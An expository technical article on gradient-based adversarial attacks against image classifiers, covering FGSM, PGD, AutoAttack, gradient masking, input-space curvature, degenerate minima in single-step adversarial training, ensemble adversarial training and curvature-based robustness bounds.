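# Input-space curvature, local linearity and the reliability of gradient-based attacks

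## What a gradient attack assumes about the loss surface

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, typically a photograph with pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Neural networks are easy to fool in this way, and researchers have proposed many defences since 2014. Defences are hard to evaluate because nobody can check every possible alteration of an image. Researchers instead run an attack, which is a search for adversarial examples, and count how often it fails.

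Most attacks follow gradients. They compute how the classifier's loss (the error score that training reduces) changes with each pixel, then change the pixels in the direction that raises it. This works well if the slope at the image predicts the loss a short distance away. If it doesn't, the attack can fail even when the model has many adversarial examples, which makes a weak model look robust.

### Searching for the worst input

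Let x be an image, written as a list of numbers between 0 and 1. A classifier maps x to one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The loss is near zero when this probability is close to 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Training adjusts the weights to fit a fixed set of images, but an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. The loss is then a function ℓ(x) of the input alone, a surface over the space of inputs.

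The attacker also needs a limit on the size of the perturbation δ. Usually, each pixel can change by at most ε, the perturbation radius. This is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry of δ, so the allowed images form a small cube centred on the original. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, the usual radius is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0–255 brightness scale.

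The cheapest attack treats the loss as one straight slope across the whole cube. On a straight slope the best move is obvious: push every pixel to its limit, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ℓ(x))

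FGSM requires a single gradient computation. It predicts that the loss will rise by ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly for logistic regression, because the score is linear in the input.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ℓ(x_t)) )

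Here α is the step size, and Π moves any pixel that has left the cube back to the nearest face. (The attack increases the loss, so "ascent" would be more accurate, but "descent" is the standard name.) In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) built both an attack and a defence on PGD. They defined the goal of a robust classifier as choosing the weights that minimize the largest loss in each image's cube, averaged over the data. The attack performs the inner maximization, which is the search for that largest loss. Adversarial training approximates the full problem by attacking the current model at every training step and updating the weights on the perturbed images. The defence therefore depends on the quality of the inner search, and a network trained against a single-step attack can learn a curved loss surface on which that step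 fails to find high-loss points.

To test how well PGD searches for high-loss points, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points in the cube around each of five test images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The runs ended in many different places but at very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher maxima. The results are decent evidence about gradient searches as a class, but they can't exclude an isolated peak that no gradient path leads to, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge.

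### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists for that image, since anyone can run the classifier on the altered version and check. If the attack fails, either the cube contains no adversarial example or the search missed it. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack, is therefore only an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy. Adding another attack can lower this bound but never raise it.

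A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof about the network. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested one MNIST model with such a proof. Its verified accuracy is at least 93.32%, and their attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies within a range of 0.64 percentage points. Its developers had reported 96.38%. Most models have no such proof, so estimates of their robustness depend entirely on the quality of the attack.

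Croce and Hein's answer was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune for each new defence:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, for 100 iterations. The step size starts at 2ε and halves when too few recent steps have raised the loss, and the search then resumes from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
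- FAB, a boundary attack, which approximates the border between the correct class and a target class by a flat plane and looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses it, again for nine targets.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's output scores and no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust under AutoAttack only if all four of its attacks, three of which depend on gradients, fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the published one for all but one of them. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. Using dissimilar attacks matters a good deal. On one CIFAR-10 defence with 79.28% accuracy on clean images, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack alone cut the accuracy to 20.44% and the four together cut it to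 18.50%. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for a new defence and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

Gradient masking, or gradient obfuscation, occurs when a model has adversarial examples but its gradients are useless to an attacker. One cause is the scale of the logits. The gradient of the cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits, and all the weights shrink towards zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 changes no decision, but it saturates the probabilities, and the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model in roughly this state. Its accuracy was 81.30% on clean images, 79.67% under Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy, and 40.22% under the full AutoAttack. Dividing the logits by a constant before attacking was enough to make plain PGD far more effective.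 The difference of logits ratio avoids the problem because it divides one gap between logits by another, so any common scale cancels.

Rescaling does not help when the loss surface itself is misleading. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) describes this form of masking, in which the network learns a loss surface so convoluted around the training images that a gradient search with few steps misses the adversarial examples there, even though the gradient is well defined.

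### How far the slope carries

Taylor's theorem puts a number on this. Near x,

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δᵀ∇ℓ(x) + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. FGSM uses the first two terms and ignores the third. If no eigenvalue of H exceeds λ in absolute value anywhere in the region, then

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| ≤ ½ λ‖δ‖²

with ‖δ‖ the ordinary Euclidean length.

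A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs. If each moves by 8/255, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, and the error can reach about 1.5λ. A classifier that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a cross-entropy of ln 10 ≈ 2.3, so an eigenvalue λ of about 1.5 allows an error of that size.

FGSM is the attack most exposed to this because it moves every pixel to its limit, which is the longest step the cube permits. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) makes the related point that, among perturbations with the same ℓ∞ norm, the linear approximation is better for those with smaller Euclidean length. PGD is less exposed because its steps are shorter. With α = 2/255, each step is a quarter as long as FGSM's, so the bound on the error of one step falls by a factor of 16, to about 0.09λ.

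Two pixels are enough to see what goes wrong. Let both perturbations range over the square |δ₁|, |δ₂| ≤ 1, and let the change in loss be

δ₁ − 0.1δ₂ + κδ₁δ₂

The gradient at the centre is (1, −0.1) whatever the value of κ, and the Hessian has eigenvalues κ and −κ.

When κ = 2, FGSM uses the signs of the gradient at the centre and moves to the corner (1, −1). The linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 1.1, but it falls by 0.9, so the attack makes the classifier more confident in the right answer. The maximum rise is 2.9, at (1, 1). FGSM moves the second pixel the wrong way because it uses only that pixel's slope at the centre, which is −0.1. The slope changes to −0.1 + 2δ₁ as the first pixel moves, and turns positive once δ₁ passes 0.05. The prediction is off by 2.0, which equals the Taylor bound of ½ × 2 × 2.

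PGD with sign steps of 0.25 makes the same mistake on its first step, moving to (0.25, −0.25). It then recomputes the gradient, which is now (0.5, 0.4), and reverses direction in the second coordinate. It continues through (0.5, 0), (0.75, 0.25), (1, 0.5) and (1, 0.75), and reaches the maximum at (1, 1) on the sixth step. If it starts at (−0.8, −0.8), however, it moves to the corner (−1, −1) and stays there, at a local maximum of +1.1. This is why careful evaluations restart PGD from several random points.

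Now set κ = 0.02. FGSM goes to (1, −1) again and gets +1.08, the best value in the square.

Suppose the classifier changes its answer only when the loss has risen by 2. FGSM then finds no adversarial example on either surface. At κ = 0.02 none exists in the square, because the loss rises by at most 1.08 there. At κ = 2 the square does contain one, but FGSM misses it. The loss and gradient at the starting image are the same in both cases, so nothing FGSM computes there distinguishes them.

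### Three measures of a misleading slope

Researchers have measured the departure from a straight slope in three ways, which mostly agree but can come apart.

Input-space curvature, the most direct of them, is the size of the eigenvalues of H. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, sort these eigenvalues into a "curvature profile". Building the full matrix for a CIFAR-10 image would mean 3,072 × 3,072 entries, so they work with its product with chosen vectors z, which takes only the difference of two gradients:

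Hz ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)) / h

The local linearity error γ, which Qin and colleagues introduced, skips the Hessian and asks for the worst miss anywhere in the cube:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|

If γ is small, FGSM comes close to the maximum loss over the cube, falling short by at most 2γ. FGSM maximizes the predicted loss, and the prediction is never off by more than γ, so the true maximum is at most γ above the predicted one and the loss FGSM reaches is at most γ below it. But finding γ also requires maximizing over the cube. Qin and colleagues did this with 50 steps of PGD. Such a search gives only a lower bound on γ because, like any other gradient search, it may miss the maximum.

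Gradient alignment is cheaper. Andriushchenko and Flammarion define it as the average cosine between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point η of the cube:

average of cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η))

The cosine similarity between two input gradients of the loss equals 1 if the loss is linear across the cube and is close to 0 if the gradients are nearly at right angles. It takes two gradients per image to compute and depends only on their directions.

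We can calculate the measures by hand on the two-pixel square. The last row of the table shows the κ = 2 surface with the entire loss multiplied by 0.01.

| Surface | Largest eigenvalue | γ | Gradient alignment | FGSM result | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 2 | 2 | 2 | about 0.43 | −0.9 | +2.9 |
| κ = 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | above 0.999 | +1.08 | +1.08 |
| κ = 2, loss × 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | about 0.43 | −0.009 | +0.029 |

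The shrunken surface has eigenvalues and a γ as small as those of the surface with κ = 0.02, yet FGSM still goes to the wrong corner. Whether a sign step goes wrong depends on curvature relative to the gradient, which gradient alignment detects. But γ better reflects how much loss FGSM missed, which was less than 0.04 and would rarely matter. Gradient alignment is also an average over random points, so it can miss a narrow region where the gradient turns, whereas γ depends on the worst point in the cube.

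### Curvature in a network made of flat pieces

An obvious objection to using second derivatives is that, in a network of ReLU units and linear layers, the Hessian of a logit is zero wherever it exists. The ReLU activation, max(0, z), which most image classifiers use, is piecewise linear, so the network is too. The input space divides into regions, and inside each region every logit is an exactly linear function of the pixels.

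The loss curves slightly inside a region because the softmax and the logarithm are not linear, though this curvature fades when the classifier is very confident. The larger effect comes from jumps in the gradient at the borders between regions, which a Hessian at a single point misses. The gradient difference above captures these jumps if h is about as large as the perturbations of interest, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose a finite h for this reason. Whether the gradient changes smoothly or in many small jumps makes no difference to an attacker who moves a distance of 1.74.

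A network's slope can change many times along a line between two inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, devised an algorithm that lists every linear piece of a network along a given line. Between an all-black image and a CIFAR-10 test image, the smallest of their three convolutional networks had about 2,600 pieces on average and the largest about 14,000. The line from an image to its FGSM version is much shorter but also crossed many pieces, in ordinary networks usually more than a random line of the same length did. This would be harmless if neighbouring pieces had nearly the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the FGSM line, weighting each piece by its length. They found an average discrepancy of more than 250%.

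The Taylor bound needs second derivatives, which a ReLU network lacks at the borders between its linear regions, but the bound's main conclusion still seems to hold. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the linearization error of ReLU networks on 512 CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 8/255. They took perturbations at the corners of the ℓ∞ cube and set varying fractions of their pixels to zero, which keeps the ℓ∞ norm at ε while reducing the Euclidean length. The error depended strongly on the Euclidean length, both for an ordinary network and for one trained with PGD. It was also much higher along FGSM perturbations than along random corners, so the linear approximation is less accurate in the direction where the attack relies on it.

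### Steep is not the same as curved

This seems to contradict the best-known early explanation of adversarial examples, in which Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Take a linear score wᵀx with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m. The FGSM perturbation changes the score by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than ε. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, εn is about 96, so a change too small to see moves the score by about 96 times the average weight magnitude.

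As evidence that linearity makes networks vulnerable, Goodfellow and colleagues showed that FGSM, an attack designed for linear models, also worked on deep ones. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it caused an error rate of 99.9% in a shallow softmax classifier and 89.4% in a maxout network, a deep network of piecewise linear units. They concluded that more nonlinear models might resist such attacks. Four years later, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argued the opposite, that adversarial training makes the loss more linear around the data and that this linearity is a source of robustness.

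Most of the conflict goes away once we separate steepness from straightness. If the loss is exactly linear across the cube, its worst rise is ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁. FGSM then measures robustness correctly, whether the gradient is large over thousands of pixels and the model is easy to attack, or the gradient is small and the model is robust. The εmn calculation is about steepness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead vary curvature while holding the loss and the gradient at the image fixed. Under a quadratic approximation, their bounds on the smallest fooling perturbation shrink as curvature grows. Similarly, in the two-pixel square, increasing κ from 0.02 to 2 leaves the starting gradient unchanged but raises the maximum from 1.08 to 2.9. So curvature can make a model less robust and also cause a one-step attack to underestimate the vulnerability.

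Sotoudeh and Thakur go further and argue that their line measurements falsify the 2014 hypothesis. They seem right to reject its assumption that an image and its adversarial version lie on one linear stretch of the network. But FGSM had succeeded on the lines they examined, and a gradient that is off by 250% can still have the right sign for enough pixels to change the classifier's answer. FGSM's success on ordinary networks showed only that the initial direction was good enough, not that the loss surface was linear. The argument from high dimension still holds without strict linearity.

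Goodfellow and colleagues listed radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near a particular point, as resistant to adversarial examples. At ε = 0.25, such a network had an error rate of 55.4%, compared with 99.9% for the softmax classifier, and had very low confidence in its mistakes. But they tested it with FGSM, which assumes that the loss changes linearly with the input, and the network is designed to be nonlinear. A stronger attack might well have found more adversarial examples.

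The same doubt applies to their experiment with adversarial training. Training a maxout network on FGSM examples cut its error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adversarial images made on the undefended network caused an error rate of 19.6% on the trained one. An attacker who has the model's own gradients ought to do at least as well as one who uses images made on a different model, but here the attack with the model's own gradients did slightly worse.

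## An ImageNet model that learned to weaken its own training attack

In the maxout experiment, adversarial images made on another model fooled the network more often than images made on the network itself, but the difference was less than two percentage points and easy to overlook. A network trained two years later on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, showed a gap in the same direction that was several times wider. Researchers have explained the cause of this second gap in detail.

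Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, adversarially trained Inception v3, a standard image classifier of the time. In each batch of 32 images they replaced 16 with adversarial versions computed on the current weights, with a radius of up to 16 steps on the 0–255 scale. Their attack was a variant of FGSM called Step-LL. It finds the class y_LL to which the network gives the lowest probability and takes one full-size step towards it:

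x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ℓ(x, y_LL))

The model was trained with Step-LL rather than plain FGSM because FGSM computes the perturbation from the correct label, and a network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. A network trained on FGSM examples correctly classified 87.0% of them at the largest radius, but only 76.6% of the unaltered images. This effect disappeared with Step-LL.

At ε = 16, the network kept 73.9% accuracy under Step-LL, against 29.5% for a network with standard training. But when Kurakin and colleagues took 20 small steps towards the least likely class instead of one large one, accuracy fell to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for the standard network. They still saw some protection against attackers who lack the weights and have to make their examples on a different network. Multi-step examples transferred poorly. Only 13% of those that fooled one copy of Inception v3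 also fooled a second copy, compared with 56% for FGSM, a single-step attack. Single-step examples transferred better, but the network seemed to resist them.

### Two ways to a low training loss

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that this hope was misplaced. Adversarial training ought to minimize the largest loss in each image's cube, but the single-step version minimizes the loss at one point, the output of the attack. If the network is flexible enough, two very different kinds of model reach the minimum of that objective:

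- The loss is close to zero everywhere in the cube, including at the attack's output. This model is robust.
- The loss is close to zero at the attack's output but high elsewhere in the cube, because the linear approximation behind the attack fits the loss badly. This model has adversarial examples that the attack doesn't find.

Tramèr and colleagues call the second a degenerate minimum. Training can end up there because the weights determine both the classifier's answers and the gradient that the attack follows. Changing them can therefore lower the training loss either by improving the classifier or by weakening the attack.

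The two-pixel surface from the previous section, δ₁ − 0.1δ₂ + κδ₁δ₂, illustrates the incentive if κ is a weight that training can adjust. FGSM moves to the corner (1, −1) whatever κ is, and the change in loss there is 1.1 − κ. Raising κ by one unit lowers the training loss by one unit, so training keeps increasing κ. Once κ passes 0.1, however, the true maximum is 0.9 + κ, at (1, 1), and it rises as fast as the training loss falls. A real network has to fit a million images at once, so this example shows that the incentive exists but not how strong it is. Tramèr and colleagues liken the result to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its formal objective in a way that its designer did not intend.

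The adversarially trained network produced weaker Step-LL perturbations, which also fooled a different network less often. On a standard Inception v4, a later model of the same family, Step-LL examples from the standard Inception v3 caused a top-1 error (the share of images for which the first guess is wrong) of 39.2%, while examples from the adversarially trained version caused 31.1%. If the network had only memorized what Step-LL perturbations look like, much as it can with leaked labels, its perturbations should have fooled other networks as often as before.

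### A steeper slope that leads nowhere

Tramèr and colleagues then measured how far a single step along the slope fell short by comparing the losses that Step-LL and a multi-step attack reached on 1,000 random test images. Going by their appendix, Step-LL reached about 19% of the multi-step loss on the standard network and 7% on the trained one. Their wording is confusing because they say that Step-LL gets "within 19%" of the optimum on the standard network and that the figure "drops to 7%" on the trained one, which read literally would make the trained network easier to attack. But the appendix describes the same ratio on MNIST as a comparison between the single-step loss and the loss of a strong multi-step attack, and a nearly linear network has the highest value, 49%. If the multi-step attack also missed the maximum loss, Step-LL's true shares of that maximum are lower still.

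The attack fooled the standard network on most images while reaching only 19% of the maximum loss. Cross-entropy has no upper bound, and a multi-step attack keeps raising it long after the classifier's answer has changed, so a small share of the maximum is often enough to change the answer.

The single-step attack also pointed in a worse direction. The average cosine between its perturbation and the multi-step one fell from 0.13 on the standard network to 0.02 on the trained network, where the two were almost at right angles. The average norm of the input gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the trained network's loss was steeper at the test images, yet a step along the gradient increased it less. A flat loss surface therefore cannot explain the weaker attack, as it could for the CIFAR-10 model whose gradient rounded to zero because its probabilities were saturated.

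Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss over a plane through a test image. One axis followed the sign of the network's own gradient, and the other followed a perpendicular direction taken from another Inception model. The loss curved sharply near the image, and the gradient there poorly predicted the loss further out. They describe these bends as small curvature artifacts near the data points. Plots of a few images are weak evidence on their own, but these are consistent with the averages.

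The damage varied across images. For each of 500 correctly classified images, Tramèr and colleagues searched for up to 100 mutually orthogonal perturbations that followed the gradient and fooled the network. At radii of 10 and above, they found none for about 80% of the images on the trained network and at least 90 for most of the others. Because the search relies on the gradient, images for which it found none may still be vulnerable.

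### Borrowed examples and a random first step

An attacker with white-box access has the network's weights and can compute its gradients. An attacker without this access can still mount a transfer attack, which means computing a perturbation on another network and using it against the target.

Without an attack, the adversarially trained Inception v3 had a top-1 error of 22.0%. Its own Step-LL attack raised this only to 26.6% on 10,000 test images, while Step-LL examples from Inception v4 raised it to 36.3%. The standard Inception v3 did worse under its own attack, as expected, with an error of 69.6% compared with 43.8% under examples from Inception v4. Tramèr and colleagues trained a second architecture, Inception ResNet v2, by the same recipe and again found a lower error under the model's own attack (21.4%) than under examples from another model (31.0%). The training gave little of the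 protection against outside attackers that Kurakin and colleagues had expected.

A transfer attack that beats a white-box attack is one sign of gradient masking. The white-box attack must have missed some adversarial examples, as in the maxout experiment. But the transfer attack can miss many too. It produced an error of 36.3% on this network, while the multi-step attack had already produced 98.5%.

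If the misleading curvature lies close to the image, an attacker might avoid it by moving away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues built an attack on this idea, with a random step of size α followed by a gradient step with the rest of the budget:

x′ = x + α · sign(random noise)

x_adv = x′ − (ε − α) · sign(∇ℓ(x′, y_LL))

They call it R+Step-LL, or R+FGSM when the gradient step is that of FGSM. It costs one gradient, the same as Step-LL. It also looks like a worse attack. They set α to ε/2, which makes the two steps equally large, so a pixel ends up where it started whenever the two steps move it in opposite directions. The top-1 error rates, in per cent, were nonetheless higher on every network:

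| Network | Step-LL | R+Step-LL | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard | 69.6 | 80.0 | 86.3 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6 | 64.8 | 58.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2, standard | 50.7 | 56.3 | 69.9 |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |

On the trained Inception v3, a random step followed by a gradient step beat two gradient steps. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the gradients at the images were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. This conclusion does not extend to the trained Inception ResNet v2, where two gradient steps did better.

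The two-pixel square with κ = 2 behaves similarly. A random step of 0.5 per pixel leads to one of four points. The gradient step reaches the maximum of 2.9 from one of them and leaves the loss between 0 and 0.6 above its starting value from the other three. FGSM always leaves the loss 0.9 below its starting value.

Tramèr and colleagues took the gain on the standard networks as a sign that loss surfaces are generally less smooth near the data. Part of the gain may simply come from shorter perturbations. Pixels that return to their starting value reduce the perturbation's Euclidean length, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the linear approximation is more accurate for shorter perturbations.

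Adding a random step to FGSM makes a good attack, but training on that attack did not make an MNIST network robust. When Tramèr and colleagues trained the network on R+FGSM examples, it classified over 90% of such examples correctly, but its accuracy under 20-step PGD was only 18.0%.

### The same minimum on other data

The same problem occurs on MNIST. Adversarial training with FGSM reduced the share of the multi-step attack's loss that the single-step attack achieved in every architecture that Tramèr and colleagues tried, in two cases to 0%. Randomly dropping input pixels during training limited the decline in one architecture, where the share fell from 25% to 8% with this dropout and from 23% to 1% without it. Dropout probably helped because the random masks vary the perturbations used in training.

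Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, followed the process over time in a CIFAR-10 network that they trained with FGSM. After 4,000 training iterations, FGSM and PGD reached similar losses at ε = 8/255. By 60,000 iterations PGD reached a far higher loss, and the loss no longer rose steadily as the FGSM perturbation grew. So this network did not start out with a misleading surface but acquired it during training. (On CIFAR-10 the change can also happen within a single pass through the data, as a later section describes.)

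It is less clear whether multi-step training can also teach a model to weaken its own training attack. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, argue that it does on MNIST. They took a network trained with PGD on ℓ∞ perturbations and attacked it with perturbations of limited Euclidean length. PGD left it with 92.8% accuracy, but an attack that approximates the direction of greatest curvature cut this to 0.0%. PGD therefore greatly overestimated the network's robustness, but only to perturbations outside the set used in training. Within the ℓ∞ cube, the new attack left 91.3% accuracy and PGD left 92.5%, so there is little sign of a hidden weakness to the perturbations used in training. Li and colleagues also attribute the failure to a loss that is too flat around the images, whereas the problem in Inception v3 was sharp curvature. They did not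 see similar results on CIFAR-10.

### Taking the attack out of the network's control

One remedy is to train against a stronger, multi-step attack, but each extra step requires another gradient computation, and Kurakin and colleagues had found no benefit from training on multi-step examples on ImageNet. Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which needs less computation. For each batch, they randomly chose either the network in training or one of a few fixed, previously trained networks, and computed the Step-LL examples on it. Examples from a fixed network don't depend on the weights being trained, so curving the loss surface can't weaken them.

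They tested the networks against attacks transferred from three architectures that were not used in training. The table gives top-1 error rates for Inception v3, including the worst result across all the transferred attacks. The last column gives the loss from Step-LL as a share of the loss from a multi-step attack.

| Training of Inception v3 | No attack | Own Step-LL | Worst transfer attack | Share of loss |
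|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% | 19% |
| Single-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% | 7% |
| Ensemble, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% | 13% |
| Ensemble, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% | 18% |

With three fixed networks, the share of loss was almost back to the standard network's level, and the network's own attack again did more harm than any attack borrowed from another network. Two gradient steps again beat R+Step-LL. Ranking the networks by error on their own Step-LL examples would put single-step adversarial training first and this network third, although this network resisted transfer attacks best. Some of its 43.3% error reflects less training on this attack, since it trained on its own Step-LL examples in only a quarter of the batches.

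Ensemble adversarial training made the gradients informative again but left the network with almost no robustness to white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged that R+Step-LL and multi-step attacks with white-box access caused about as many errors as on the original trained network. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) reports a top-1 accuracy of 1.3% for ensemble adversarial training under the worst of several white-box attacks with up to ten steps, compared with 1.5% for single-step adversarial training and 0.7% for standard training. The last two figures are the same as those Kurakin and colleagues reported in 2016.

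Tramèr and colleagues meant their method to stop only attackers without the weights. Against such attackers, their Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 submissions in the opening round of a 2017 competition on defences, with 95.3% accuracy on an easy set of images. Dong, Liao and colleagues soon strengthened these attacks in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) by adding up gradients over successive steps, so that one misleading gradient matters less, and by attacking six networks at once. Their examples fooled the three ensemble-trained networks 37.6%, 40.3% and 23.3% of the time when each was left out of the six. This was about twice the rate without momentum, though the six always included the other two ensemble-trained networks. Kannan and colleagues made examples on a network trained with multi-step adversarial training, and cut the accuracy of an ensemble-trained Inception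 v3 under transfer attacks from 66.6% to 47.1%.

Later transfer attacks did not need a defended network as a source. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) generates adversarial examples on four standard networks and reports an average success rate above 98.6% across those four plus three ensemble-trained networks. Even if the attack fooled the four source networks every time, its success rate on the other three must have averaged more than 96%.

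Tramèr and colleagues had also left out attackers who can query the network and observe its outputs. *Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks* (2020) describes such an attack, limited to 10,000 queries and the same radius of 16/256. The attack reduced the accuracy of the Inception v3 trained with three fixed networks from 73.4% to 1.8%.

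## How adversarial training lowers curvature, and the CURE regularizer

Training on single-step examples gave Inception v3 a loss surface that curved sharply near the images. Training on examples from a stronger attack usually lowers the curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured this effect in 2018, derived bounds that link curvature to robustness, and designed a training method that lowers curvature directly. They concluded that low curvature is the main reason adversarial training works. Their networks have remained fairly robust under later attacks, but the evidence for the causal claim is weaker.

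### Curvature before and after fine-tuning

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues started with ResNet-18 networks (a standard 18-layer image classifier) already trained to classify CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They then fine-tuned these networks on adversarial examples, for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. Comparing the same network before and after fine-tuning makes it easier to attribute any change to the adversarial examples. They generated the examples with DeepFool, an attack that approximates the border between classes by a flat surface, moves the image towards it, and repeats until the predicted class changes.

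They compared the networks by their curvature profiles, the sorted eigenvalues of the input Hessian (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image), averaged over 100 random test images. Only a few eigenvalues were large, so the loss curved strongly in a few directions and was nearly straight in the rest. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the large eigenvalues. In plots of two-dimensional slices through the input space, the decision boundary also became flatter and moved further from the image.

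The fine-tuned CIFAR-10 network was more robust, and different attacks gave much closer estimates of its robustness. The table gives the accuracy under each attack at ε = 4/255, half the usual radius.

| Attack | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Testing the original network with FGSM alone would have overestimated its robust accuracy by at least 37.8 percentage points. On the fine-tuned network, accuracy under FGSM is within 4.1 points of accuracy under 20-step PGD. We'd expect this from a loss surface with lower curvature. When the gradient changes direction less, extra steps help an attacker less, so a single-step attack like FGSM gives a more reliable estimate of robustness.

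The fine-tuned network is more robust, since every attack in the table fools it less often, yet simple attacks work on it as well as complex ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this combination paradoxical and describe the second property as being "easier to fool", though "easier to evaluate" would be a better description.

A small gap between FGSM and PGD does not by itself show that either attack is reliable. Both follow the gradient of the cross-entropy, so both fail if it vanishes, as it nearly did in the CIFAR-10 model with saturated probabilities. Here, the measured fall in curvature is independent evidence that the attacks agree because the gradient is informative.

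### A bound on the smallest fooling perturbation

It isn't obvious why a straighter loss should make a network more robust as well as easier to test. The theorem that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues offer as an explanation covers a classifier with two classes. It classifies x correctly as long as the loss stays below a threshold t, which is ln 2 for the logarithmic loss. Let c = t − ℓ(x) be the rise in loss that an attacker needs, g the gradient at x, ν ≥ 0 the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and u the corresponding eigenvector, with length 1. Suppose that the second-order Taylor approximation of the loss is exact, and let r* be the perturbation of smallest Euclidean length that reaches the threshold. Then

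(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|gᵀu|/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/(gᵀu)²) − 1)

A perturbation of length α can raise the loss by at most ‖g‖α + ½να², which it does when it points along both the gradient and the most curved direction. Setting this maximum equal to c and solving for α gives the lower bound. The upper bound comes from moving along u, in whichever direction raises the loss, until the loss reaches the threshold. The resulting perturbation fools the classifier, so the shortest one that does can't be longer.

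With ‖g‖ = c = 1, the lower bound simplifies to (√(1 + 2ν) − 1)/ν:

- As ν approaches 0, the bound approaches 1, which is the distance on a straight slope.
- At ν = 4 it is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5.
- At ν = 12 it is (5 − 1)/12 ≈ 0.33.

The loss and its slope at the image are the same in all three cases, but higher curvature allows an adversarial example to lie closer to the image. The effect weakens as curvature grows. Raising ν from 0 to 4 halves the distance, while raising it from 4 to 12 shortens the remaining distance by only a third.

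The two bounds coincide if the gradient points exactly along u. Over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the average absolute cosine between the gradient and u was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. With these average cosines and ν = 4, the theorem's bounds on the distance are 0.5 and 0.61 before fine-tuning, and 0.5 and 0.52 after it.

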